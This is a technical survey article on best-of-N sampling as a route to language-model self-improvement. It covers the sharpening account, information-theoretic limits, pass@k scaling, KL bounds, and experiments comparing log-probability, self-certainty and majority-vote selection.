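# Best-of-N Sampling as Self-Improvement: The Sharpening Account and Its Limits

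## Best-of-N sampling and the puzzle of improvement without new data

Best-of-N sampling is a way of getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The user draws N responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring response. Often the score comes from outside the model, either from a program that checks answers or from a second model trained to recognise good ones. It can also come from the model that wrote the responses, for example from the probability it assigns to each. In that case no outside information is added, yet the chosen answer is often better than a single sample. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this mechanism sharpening, because the selection moves probability towards responses that the model already favours.

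### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, set out in their survey:

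π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The prompt is x, the response is y with tokens y₁ to y_T, and π is the base model that generates the samples. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Long responses have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, a response of 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of less than one in a billion.

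Sampling means picking each next token at random in proportion to its probability, adding it to the text, and repeating. The response with probability 0.36 appears in about 36 runs out of 100.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. A temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that text can start to degrade at temperatures above 1.

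Greedy decoding, the limit of sampling as temperature approaches zero, takes the most probable token at every step, but it does not always produce the most probable response. Suppose a model opens with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). After A, two continuations each have probability 0.5; after B, one continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a response with probability 0.30, while the best response starting with B has probability 0.36. Even so, greedy decoding is usually the best choice when a user wants a single correct response, according to *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*.

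Majority voting samples several responses and returns the most common final answer. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant bill with a $10 appetiser, four $20 main courses and a 20% tip. Three sampled solutions give $108, $96 and $108. The $96 solution leaves out the appetiser, and the vote returns the correct answer, $108. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) offers the intuition that there are many ways to get a question wrong and few ways to get it right, so correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. But if the model makes the same mistake in most responses, the vote returns the wrong answer.

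Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each independent sample is right with probability 0.1, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and pass@50 is above 99%. Computing pass@k requires knowing the right answer, so it describes what a perfect selector could achieve with those samples. A real selector can do far worse. If one wrong answer to the same question has probability 0.3, a vote over 50 samples will almost always return it. Voting also levels off sooner as samples are added. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, pass@k kept rising with more samples, while majority voting had reached 97% of its large-sample accuracy by 64 samples on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by 16 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

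The last tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. D(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over responses drawn from P, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the base model gives the answers 108 and 96 probability 0.5 each, and a modified model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the modified model from the base model is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q changes the divergence to 0.51.

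### The procedure, and where the score comes from

Best-of-N itself takes three steps:

1. Draw N independent responses to the prompt from the base model, at a temperature above zero so that they differ.
2. Compute a score for each response.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the rest.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that the compute required grows roughly in proportion to N. They also point out that drawing more samples raises the chance that the pool contains a good response but does not ensure that the selector picks it. The selector's choice depends on the score, which can come from three different sources.

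The reward can come from the model itself, in which case it is a self-reward. The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the response, log π(y|x), which is −1.02 for a response with probability 0.36. Since every extra token lowers this number, some researchers divide it by the response's length. Majority voting also uses a self-reward. As Huang, Block and colleagues point out, it amounts to scoring a response by the total probability of all responses that share its final answer. The model can also be prompted to grade its own responses.

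A reward model is a separate model trained to score responses. It learns from human preferences between responses or from solutions marked right or wrong, which may give it information that the base model lacked. Niu and colleagues trace the standard form of best-of-N in mathematics to a scorer of this kind that ranked sampled solutions. A reward model only approximates the true reward, which is the quality the user wants.

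An external verifier checks the response without relying on a learned judgment of it. Unit tests run the code, a proof checker goes through the proof line by line, and a calculator could check the restaurant bill. If the base model gave its highest probability to the solution that ends in 96, a log-probability score would select that solution, but checking it with a calculator would show that it is wrong.

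Only the reward model and the external verifier can bring in outside information. A system can use either and still be called "self-improving". In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require the loop to run without continuing human supervision, but allow it to include teacher models, verifiers and reward models. Many "self-improving" systems therefore learn from something other than themselves, so their improvement is not puzzling.

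### The puzzle

The puzzle concerns the systems that score themselves. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what any processing can achieve. Write X for the right answer, Z for the model's weights and Y for whatever response comes out at the end. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If Y depends on X only through Z, then

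I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

Best-of-N with a self-reward meets that condition, because the samples, the scores and the final choice all come from the weights and from random numbers that are independent of the right answer.

To illustrate the inequality, suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room, and a model with no evidence about the toss gives "heads" probability 0.6. Taking the majority vote of 50 samples raises the probability of answering "heads" to about 0.9, but the answer is still right only half the time because voting adds no information about the toss.

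Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the argument to training. If a model generates data and the next model learns from that data alone, the next model cannot have more information about the task than the first. They call such a loop information-closed. In practice, they argue, finite samples and imperfect training cause some information to be lost each round, so performance degrades. An external signal opens the loop to the extent that it carries information about the task that the loop does not already contain. They include frozen judges among such signals, but a frozen copy of the base model, though stable, can give verdicts containing only information that was already in the base model's weights.

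They also describe a case from their own work in which a judge model had to infer the grading criteria from context, and each version trained on the previous version's verdicts. The judge grew steadily harsher until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses it judged stayed the same. They give no figures, so the case is more an illustration than a measurement.

Yet some papers report success. Huang, Gu and colleagues sampled 32 worked solutions to each training question from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached the majority answer, without supplying the correct answers at any stage. Accuracy on GSM8K under majority voting rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

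In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B generate four responses to each prompt and grade them out of five, then trained it to prefer its highest-rated response to its lowest-rated one. Over successive versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. The process still used outside information, since it began from human-written examples, including human rankings of responses, and another model, Claude 2, helped to decide when to stop training. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

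The newest reports use less outside input. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), Sick, Hoyer and colleagues gave the small model Gemma 4 E2B only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model wrote its own questions and answers and discarded those it could not reproduce. They then trained a copy given only the question to match the token probabilities of a copy also given the answer. No verifier or stronger teacher supplied the training signal. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 37.5% to 47.7%. The method may still have relied on labels to decide when to stop training, since the paper lists a label-free stopping rule as future work.

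The same puzzle arose before language models. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play using only the rules of the game and its own practice games. By the usual measures of information, it learned almost nothing, since the rules and the training algorithm are both short. The paper attributes this to classical information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. The sharpening account similarly holds that the good response is already in the model's distribution, and that self-improvement makes it reachable with less computation. On that reading the theorem is correct, but a model can give better answers without gaining new information.

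### What would count as a gain

For any of this to matter, the improvement has to be real. A sensible test is whether the method gives more correct answers than the same model gives under good ordinary decoding, at a stated sampling cost. Both halves of that test do work, as the GSM8K figures from Huang, Gu and colleagues make plain:

| | One greedy response | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 56.5% | 74.4% |
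| After self-training | 73.5% | 82.1% |

The original model already scored 74.4% with voting, so most of the rise from 56.5% to 73.5% consists of getting the vote's accuracy from a single response. This is a useful saving in compute, and it extends to voting itself, since a vote over five samples after training beat a vote over 32 from the original model. The rise from 74.4% to 82.1% is better evidence that the answers themselves improved, because both figures include voting.

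The ten-point MMLU gain that Sick and colleagues report is a poor guide to how much self-training helps, because it is for a model that answers without reasoning first. Self-training brought that model to 47.7%, but the untrained model scores 69.9% when it writes out its reasoning, and self-training then adds only 1.2 points. Other gains remained when the baseline model was also allowed to reason, including one of 8.2 points on GSM8K, so the method does have some effect.

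The same caution applies to best-of-N without any training. Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 responses at temperature 1 and kept the most probable one. This beat a single sample at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task they tried. It beat greedy decoding, which generates one response instead of 50, for some combinations but not others.

Noise can also look like improvement. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, using greedy decoding and no training between runs. The model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Greedy decoding should give the same output every time, but serving many requests at once perturbs the computation. When they sent the requests one by one, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4. Drawing more samples did not remove the problem. On a set of competition problems,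 the model failed 25 problems in all 128 attempts at each. In a second round of 128 attempts, again without training, it solved seven of those 25, each exactly once. Xu and colleagues therefore repeat the same evaluation many times on the untrained model and pool the results. They count a problem as improved only when the trained model's success rate is clearly higher than the pooled results.

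## How choosing one of N samples changes a model's output

Chance alone can explain the seven problems that Qwen3-8B solved only in its second round of 128 attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability 0.01 still fails all 128 independent attempts about 28% of the time. The same calculation shows what best-of-N sampling can achieve and how many samples it needs.

### The chance that the pool contains a good response

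If each sample is good with probability p, all N miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so pass@N is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.05, a perfect checker would give best-of-N an accuracy of 40% with 10 samples and 92% with 50.

The number of samples needed is roughly inversely proportional to p. A 90% chance of at least one success takes about 2.3/p samples, which is 45 when p is 0.05, about 2,300 when p is 0.001, and 2.3 million when p is one in a million. A user who checks each sample as it arrives can stop at the first success, after 1/p samples on average.

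The calculation assumes that p stays the same from one run to the next. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this using published logs in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times, in five sessions. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce.

### The distribution that selection produces

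Most scores rank responses on a scale, whereas a checker only sorts them into good and bad. We can lay all possible responses end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in order of increasing score, and give each a length equal to its probability. Drawing a sample is then the same as picking a random point on the line and returning the response there. Best-of-N picks N random points and returns the response at the point closest to 1.

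All N points fall to the left of a position u with probability u^N. Suppose that no two responses have the same score, and that response y occupies the stretch from F⁻ to F. F is the share of base-model samples that score no higher than y, and F⁻ is the share that score strictly lower, so the length of the stretch is π(y|x). Best-of-N returns y when the rightmost point lands in that stretch, which has probability

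π_N(y|x) = F^N − (F⁻)^N

This rule comes from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). One of the paper's examples is a model with three responses, whose probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Choosing the best of two samples changes these to 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19, and choosing the best of ten changes them to roughly 0, 0.35 and 0.65. The middle response becomes more likely at first because it beats the worst one, then less likely as the best one appears more often among the samples. For the best response, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − p, so the rule reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N.

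A long response has a tiny probability, so its F and F⁻ nearly coincide. The difference between their Nth powers is then close to the slope of u^N at F, which is N·F^(N−1), times the length of the stretch:

π_N(y|x) ≈ N · F^(N−1) · π(y|x)

Choosing the highest-scoring of N samples multiplies the probability of each response by N·F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of the model's responses that score lower. This formula is exact when the score is continuous and has no ties. With ten samples, the factor is 10 at the top of the ranking and about 0.02 in the middle. It equals 1 at F = 0.77, so only responses in the top 23% become more likely. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes best-of-N in the same way, giving each response a weight of u^(N−1), where u is its position in the ranking.

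Because the factor depends only on F, the size of the scores does not matter. A score that puts the best answer slightly ahead of the second best has the same effect as one that puts it far ahead. If several responses tie for the top score and ties are broken at random, their relative probabilities stay the same. For example, selecting with a unit test that every correct program passes makes correct programs more likely as a group without favouring any one of them.

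### Diminishing returns and distance from the base model

A response's position in the ranking, F, is also called its quantile. The average quantile of a single sample is 1/2. To find the average for best-of-N, suppose we draw one extra sample. With no ties, each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to score highest, so the selected response scores higher than the extra one with probability N/(N + 1), which is also its average quantile. Going from 1 sample to 10 raises the average from 0.50 to 0.91, while going from 10 to 100 raises it only to 0.99.

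The multiplying factor also gives the KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the base model, which is the average logarithm of the factor over the responses that best-of-N returns. That average is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log F. Under best-of-N the average of log F is −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The table gives values in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

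| N | Responses that become more likely | Average quantile | KL from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | top 50% | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 10 | top 23% | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| 100 | top 4.5% | 0.99 | 3.62 |

The score can keep rising after the quantile has almost stopped, since some of the top 1% of responses may score far above the rest. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that if the scores' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the average gain over a single sample is at most √(2·KL) standard deviations. This limit is 1.67 for ten samples and 2.69 for a hundred. If the scores are exactly normal, the actual gains are 1.54 and 2.51, so ten times the computation adds about one standard deviation.

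Many papers had used the KL formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is only an upper bound. The line of responses explains why. The formula gives the exact divergence between the distribution of the rightmost of N random points and that of a single random point. But the user sees only which response the point landed on, not where in that response's stretch it fell. By the data-processing inequality, discarding that detail cannot increase the divergence.

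The formula can give a value far above the actual divergence. In another example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one with probability 1/2^N, so it soon returns the better one almost every time, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats at N = 10 and grows without limit as N increases.

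For long responses, the formula's error is negligible. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With 100 samples and a δ of one in a billion, this bound is about 0.00002 nats. The formula fails when the same response is likely to appear more than once among the N samples. For "What is the capital of France?", which Gemma 9B answers in only a few ways, the formula was too high once N reached about 20. For the formula to be exact, Mroueh requires that different responses always have different scores and that the scores vary continuously.

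Researchers use the divergence as a rough guide to how much of the base model's other behaviour remains. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-N with sampling until a response passes a fixed score. They found that best-of-N wins more comparisons against the base model at a given divergence, but the fixed threshold raises the score more for a given amount of computation.

### What selection cannot do

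The factor N·F^(N−1) is never greater than N, so best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. It therefore takes at least on the order of 1/p samples to turn a response of probability p into the usual output. A response that the base model never produces still has probability zero.

The same quantity appears in more general theory. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure compute by the number of samples a method draws and scores. They define coverage relative to a target, which is a better way of answering that the user would like to match. Their coefficient is the target's probability for a response divided by the base model's, averaged over the target's responses. If the target always gives one particular response of base probability p, the coefficient is 1/p, so a high value means poor coverage. They prove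 that when the score contains errors and the coefficient is large, no selection method can guarantee to come close to the target.

The derivation holds whether or not the score measures what the user wants, and a log-probability score may not measure that. Selecting by a score unrelated to correctness can still move the output distribution by up to 3.62 nats at N = 100, but average accuracy does not change.

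### Repeated sampling in practice

The best-known measurements are in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which used up to 10,000 independent samples per problem from models now several generations old. The paper reports coverage, its term for pass@k averaged over a benchmark. The tasks included MATH, competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues that a model must fix.

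| Model and benchmark | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

The 56% on SWE-bench Lite was well above 43%, the best single-attempt result at the time. However, the same tests were used to identify a successful fix and to grade it, so the figure applies to a user who already has those tests. For 11.3% of the issues, the same code could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, though removing those issues changed the results little.

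Sampling a cheap model several times could also cost less than using a better model once. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

The Pythia result on CodeContests shows how the base model limits what sampling can achieve. Brown and colleagues suggest that these models had seen too little code in training. After ten thousand failures on any one problem, a success probability above about 0.0003 is unlikely, though success may still be possible. At that rate, a 90% chance of at least one success would take more than 7,000 samples.

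With 10,000 samples per problem, Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of the problems. If every problem had the average success probability of 0.0002, it would have solved about 86%. That calculation is valid for each problem separately, but applying it to a benchmark average overestimates the share solved. Bay and Yearick prove that this happens whenever problems differ in difficulty. A few problems that the model sometimes solves can account for most of the average, while thousands of samples fail to solve the others.

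Differences in difficulty also explain why benchmark curves rise so slowly. On a single problem, doubling the number of samples squares the probability of failure, so a 10% chance of failing becomes 1%. But if a benchmark's problems have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k samples is 1/(k + 1), and doubling the samples only roughly halves it. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that when Pythia models attempted 128 MATH problems, failure fell exponentially on each problem, but the benchmark average followed a power law, in which each doubling of k removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. They prove that for large k the average depends on how many problems have success probabilities close to zero.

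Those problems are the hardest to measure. A problem with a success probability of 0.001 yields a success in 16 samples less than 2% of the time, so it looks much like an impossible one. With 1,000 samples, it would be solved 63% of the time. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) try to address this by fitting a smooth curve (a beta distribution) to the spread of difficulty and giving more of the sampling budget to the hardest problems. Their forecasts came closer than those of earlier methods to results from 10,000 samples per problem.

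A forecast of this kind still depends on the assumed curve. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that results from n samples per problem do not in general determine pass@k for any k above n, even for a benchmark with unlimited problems. They tested this on four sets of results from Brown and colleagues. With 16 samples per problem, the data were consistent with a range of failure rates at 1,000 samples, which differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. In the GSM8K results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one problem had 13 correct answers in 10,000 attempts, while the model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve easily misses such an outlier. When Singh and Singh smoothed the observed success rates to allow for chance, the beta forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor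 of at least 85.

Without an answer key, selection again fell far short of pass@k. Brown and colleagues used majority voting and a reward model to select from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's samples on MATH. As the number of samples grew from 100 to 10,000, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the most that any of their selection methods improved was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick found a similar gap on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. With 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at least one sample was correct for 88% of the problems, but majority voting returned a correct answer for 45%.

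Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, since the benchmarks check only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct GSM8K solutions and found the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 solutions they read were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem with a wrong answer key. A better score could therefore have relied on real differences in reasoning, at least on these simpler problems.

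## Using the model's own probability as the reward

A user without an answer key can still score responses by their log-probability. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates a probability for every token it samples. Huang, Block and colleagues base their theory of sharpening on this score because it is the simplest one that uses only the model.

Huang and colleagues' account combines two claims. The first, which they prove under stated conditions, is that an algorithm can find responses with unusually high probability under the model, using only samples and their probabilities. The second, the sharpening hypothesis, is that such responses tend to be better answers. This hypothesis can hold for one model and task and fail for another, so only experiments can test it.

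### Why the search is hard

Huang and colleagues start from the common observation that language models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. Log-probability is a clear example. Computing it for a 500-token response takes a single pass through the model, but finding the most probable response of that length by brute force would mean comparing every possible one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible responses has more than 2,300 digits. Greedy decoding is faster but does not reliably find the most probable response.

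The search is NP-hard in the worst case. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses max-cut, a standard NP-hard problem: divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run from one group to the other. Huang and colleagues construct a simple language model with two tokens, +1 and −1, which writes a response in three stages:

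1. For each point in the network, it writes +1 or −1 with equal probability. These tokens divide the points into two groups.
2. It writes one more token, which is more likely to be +1 the more links run between the groups.
3. It writes a final token. If the previous token was +1, this one is almost certainly +1 as well. Otherwise it is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Every division of the points is equally likely, so the last two tokens determine which response is most probable. A −1 at stage 2 halves a response's probability at stage 3. The most probable response therefore has +1 at stage 2 and the division with the most links between groups. Sampling from this model and scoring its responses are both fast, but finding its most probable response means solving max-cut.

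Best-of-N does not avoid this problem. With 100 points, no response has a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so finding a particular one would take about 10³⁰ samples. The method works when the most probable response already has a reasonable probability. If that probability is p, Huang and colleagues prove that ln(1/ρ)/p samples are enough to find it with a failure rate of at most ρ. For a failure rate of 10%, this is about 2.3/p samples.

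Searching for the model's most probable response does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the gain comes from computation. The weights already determine that response, just as a number determines its prime factors before anyone computes them. But a single random sample can lose some of the information in the weights, and a search may recover part of it.

### A two-step example

Even with two-token responses, best-of-N can find a response that greedy decoding misses. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, four endings are equally likely. After B, one ending has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1.

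| First token | Ending | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | any of four | 0.15 each |
| B (0.4) | the likely one | 0.36 |
| B (0.4) | the unlikely one | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks A and produces a response with probability 0.15, less than half that of the most probable response. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 does not help either, because it raises the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.69 and reduces the chance of sampling the most probable response from 0.36 to 0.30.

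Best-of-N by log-probability returns the most probable response whenever it appears among the samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.64^N. That is 89% for 5 samples and 99% for 10.

Huang and colleagues define sharpening with two tolerances. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the base model's most probable response. If several responses tie for most probable, the definition uses their total probability. For example, a (0.05, 0.1)-sharpened model produces the base model's top response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. In the two-step example, choosing the best of 10 samples achieves a δ of about 0.01 on that prompt.

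A much looser δ is enough if the user decodes greedily. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding finds the most probable response whenever that response has a probability above 1/2. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and since none of these is above 1, each is at least as large as the product. If the product is above 1/2, then every token of the response has more than half of the probability at its step, so greedy decoding picks it.

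The guarantee does not extend below 1/2. Suppose B has probability 0.49 and a single ending, while A has probability 0.51 and many endings. The most probable response then has probability 0.49, and greedy decoding misses it because it picks A first.

This result makes it easier to train a sharpened model. In the two-step example, choosing the best of two samples returns the top response with probability 0.59. A model trained to reproduce that distribution exactly would always return the top response under greedy decoding, using one sample instead of two.

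### Probable and correct are different properties

The definition of a sharpened model does not mention correctness. A model that always gives the base model's favourite wrong answer is perfectly sharpened.

In the two-step example, best-of-10 can help or hurt, depending on which responses are right. If the response with probability 0.36 is right and A leads to four different wrong answers, greedy decoding is wrong and best-of-10 is right 99% of the time. If instead A leads to four wordings of the right answer and the response with probability 0.36 is wrong, greedy decoding is right, a single sample is right 60% of the time, and best-of-10 is wrong 99% of the time. The theory's guarantees are the same in both cases because the model's probabilities are the same.

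The second case is a realistic worry because log-probability is computed for one exact text. If the model can phrase an answer in many ways, the answer's probability is split among them. A majority vote counts all the phrasings together, and in the second case a vote over 50 samples returns the right answer more than 90% of the time.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, call a natural argument for the sharpening hypothesis too simple. The argument is that most of the text models learn from is correct, so correct continuations should be more probable. Zenn and Geiping point to beam search, an older method that keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. Keeping more of them brings the search closer to the most probable full response, but researchers repeatedly found that this made the text worse or more repetitive.

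Huang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that a model's own probability is related to the quality of its responses. First, earlier self-training methods had succeeded, which would be surprising if self-rewards were unrelated to quality. Second, they plotted the log-probabilities of sampled responses for four combinations of model and task. Correct responses had noticeably higher log-probabilities than wrong ones in three of them, and the difference was less clear in the fourth. However, best-of-N compares responses to the same question, while each plot combines responses to many questions. Easy questions may have responses that are both probable and correct, which would produce such a difference even if log-probability could not separate right from wrong on any single question.

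The theorem is also hard to apply to long responses. Even the most probable long text has a tiny probability, so 50 samples will almost certainly miss it. Huang and colleagues argue that coverage may be good in practice, citing results in which repeated sampling often produced a correct answer. But any text that reached the right answer counted as a success in those results, whereas the theorem requires sampling one particular text.

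A looser definition partly addresses this by also accepting responses that are nearly as probable as the best one. In the two-step example, if we accept any response at least 40% as probable as the best one, all four endings of A qualify, and the acceptable responses have a total probability of 0.96. This makes the search easier but the result less specific. When responses are long, an experiment with 50 samples mostly tests whether, among the responses a model ordinarily writes, the more probable ones are better.

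### Other scores that need only the model

Sharpening can use any self-reward, but Huang and colleagues develop their theory only for log-probability. They also test two other scores, for which they give no guarantees.

Length-normalised log-probability divides the log-probability by the number of tokens:

log π(y|x) / |y|

This correction for length can reverse a ranking. Suppose one response has 50 tokens with probability 0.9 each and another has 200 tokens with probability 0.95 each. The short response is about 147 times as probable, even though each of its tokens is less probable. After normalisation, the long response ranks higher, with a score of −0.051 against −0.105.

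The same correction is common in multiple-choice tests. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses it to keep a model from scoring well on an option such as "(0,0)" merely because the option is short. But the correction can introduce the opposite bias, toward long responses. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that the average log-probability of tokens rises steadily from the beginning of a response to its end. A long response has more of these late, high-probability tokens, which raise its average whether or not the reasoning is good.

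Majority voting avoids the problem of an answer's probability being divided among different wordings. But it needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it cannot choose between two essays.

Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced, works for open-ended text as well. It looks at the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens, where log-probability uses only the token that the model sampled. For a response of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is

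−(1/nV) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · p(j | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

The inner sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary and the outer sum over every position i in the response. The result is the average KL divergence of the model's distribution from a uniform one, so it is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model concentrates probability on a few tokens.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.43, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. If the model samples one of the tokens with probability 0.01, the log-probability at that step is −4.6, but self-certainty is still 2.08. Every token has equal weight, so with a large vocabulary the score depends mainly on how improbable the unlikely tokens are.

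Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with length-normalised log-probability on MATH problems, using 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones. Length-normalised log-probability did not clearly separate them, and it was especially high for responses that contained no answer. Still, selecting the response with the highest self-certainty was less accurate on MATH than a majority vote over the same number of samples. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) raises the further concern that in agents, which are models that act over many steps, high self-certainty may reflect common patterns of language more than progress towards the goal.

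Kang and colleagues got better results by combining self-certainty with voting. They rank the N responses by self-certainty and give the response at rank r a weight of (N − r + 1)^p. Suppose five responses include the right answer at ranks 1 and 3 and the same wrong answer at ranks 2, 4 and 5. An ordinary vote returns the wrong answer by three to two. With p = 1, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the right answer wins by 8 to 7. Setting p to 0 gives an ordinary vote, and a very large p selects by self-certainty alone. The weighted vote consistently beat an ordinary one in their reasoning tests. However, tuning p on problems with known answers would bring in some outside information.

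The model can also grade its own responses, as in the self-rewarding experiments of Yuan and colleagues. Huang and colleagues note that their definition of sharpening covers this case, but they did not test it. Self-grading takes more compute than the other scores because each grade requires another call to the model. In a related method, the model sees all N responses at once and picks the one most consistent with the others. Kang and colleagues cite results in which this method's accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of responses rose from 8 to 16.

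### What selection achieved in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N with seven general-purpose models: four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5. The six tasks were MATH, GSM8K, ProntoQA (true-or-false logic puzzles), and the college biology, physics and chemistry parts of MMLU. They used up to 256 questions per task, put one worked example in the prompt and limited responses to 512 tokens. For each question they drew up to 50 responses at temperature 1, and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds.

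Log-probability selection beat a single sample at temperature 1 in all 42 combinations of model and task, but greedy decoding was a much harder baseline. The table compares selection by each score, using 50 samples, with greedy decoding. The changes in accuracy are relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

| Score | Combinations in which it beat greedy decoding | Median change in accuracy |
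|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 24 of 42 | +2% |
| Length-normalised log-probability | 32 of 42 | +3% |
| Majority vote | 40 of 42 | +11% |

Many of the changes for log-probability are too small to mean much, and half lie between about −3% and +6%. An accuracy near 70% on 256 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the MMLU subjects have only 100 to 144 questions each. Majority voting on the same 50 samples has a clearer advantage. It was more accurate than log-probability in 36 of the 42 combinations, including all 14 on MATH and GSM8K.

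Converting the relative changes into accuracies shows how much the results varied:

| Model and task | Greedy | Log-probability | Length-normalised | Majority vote | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini, MATH | 68% | 74% | 68% | 81% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 23% | 29% | 30% | 40% | 82% |
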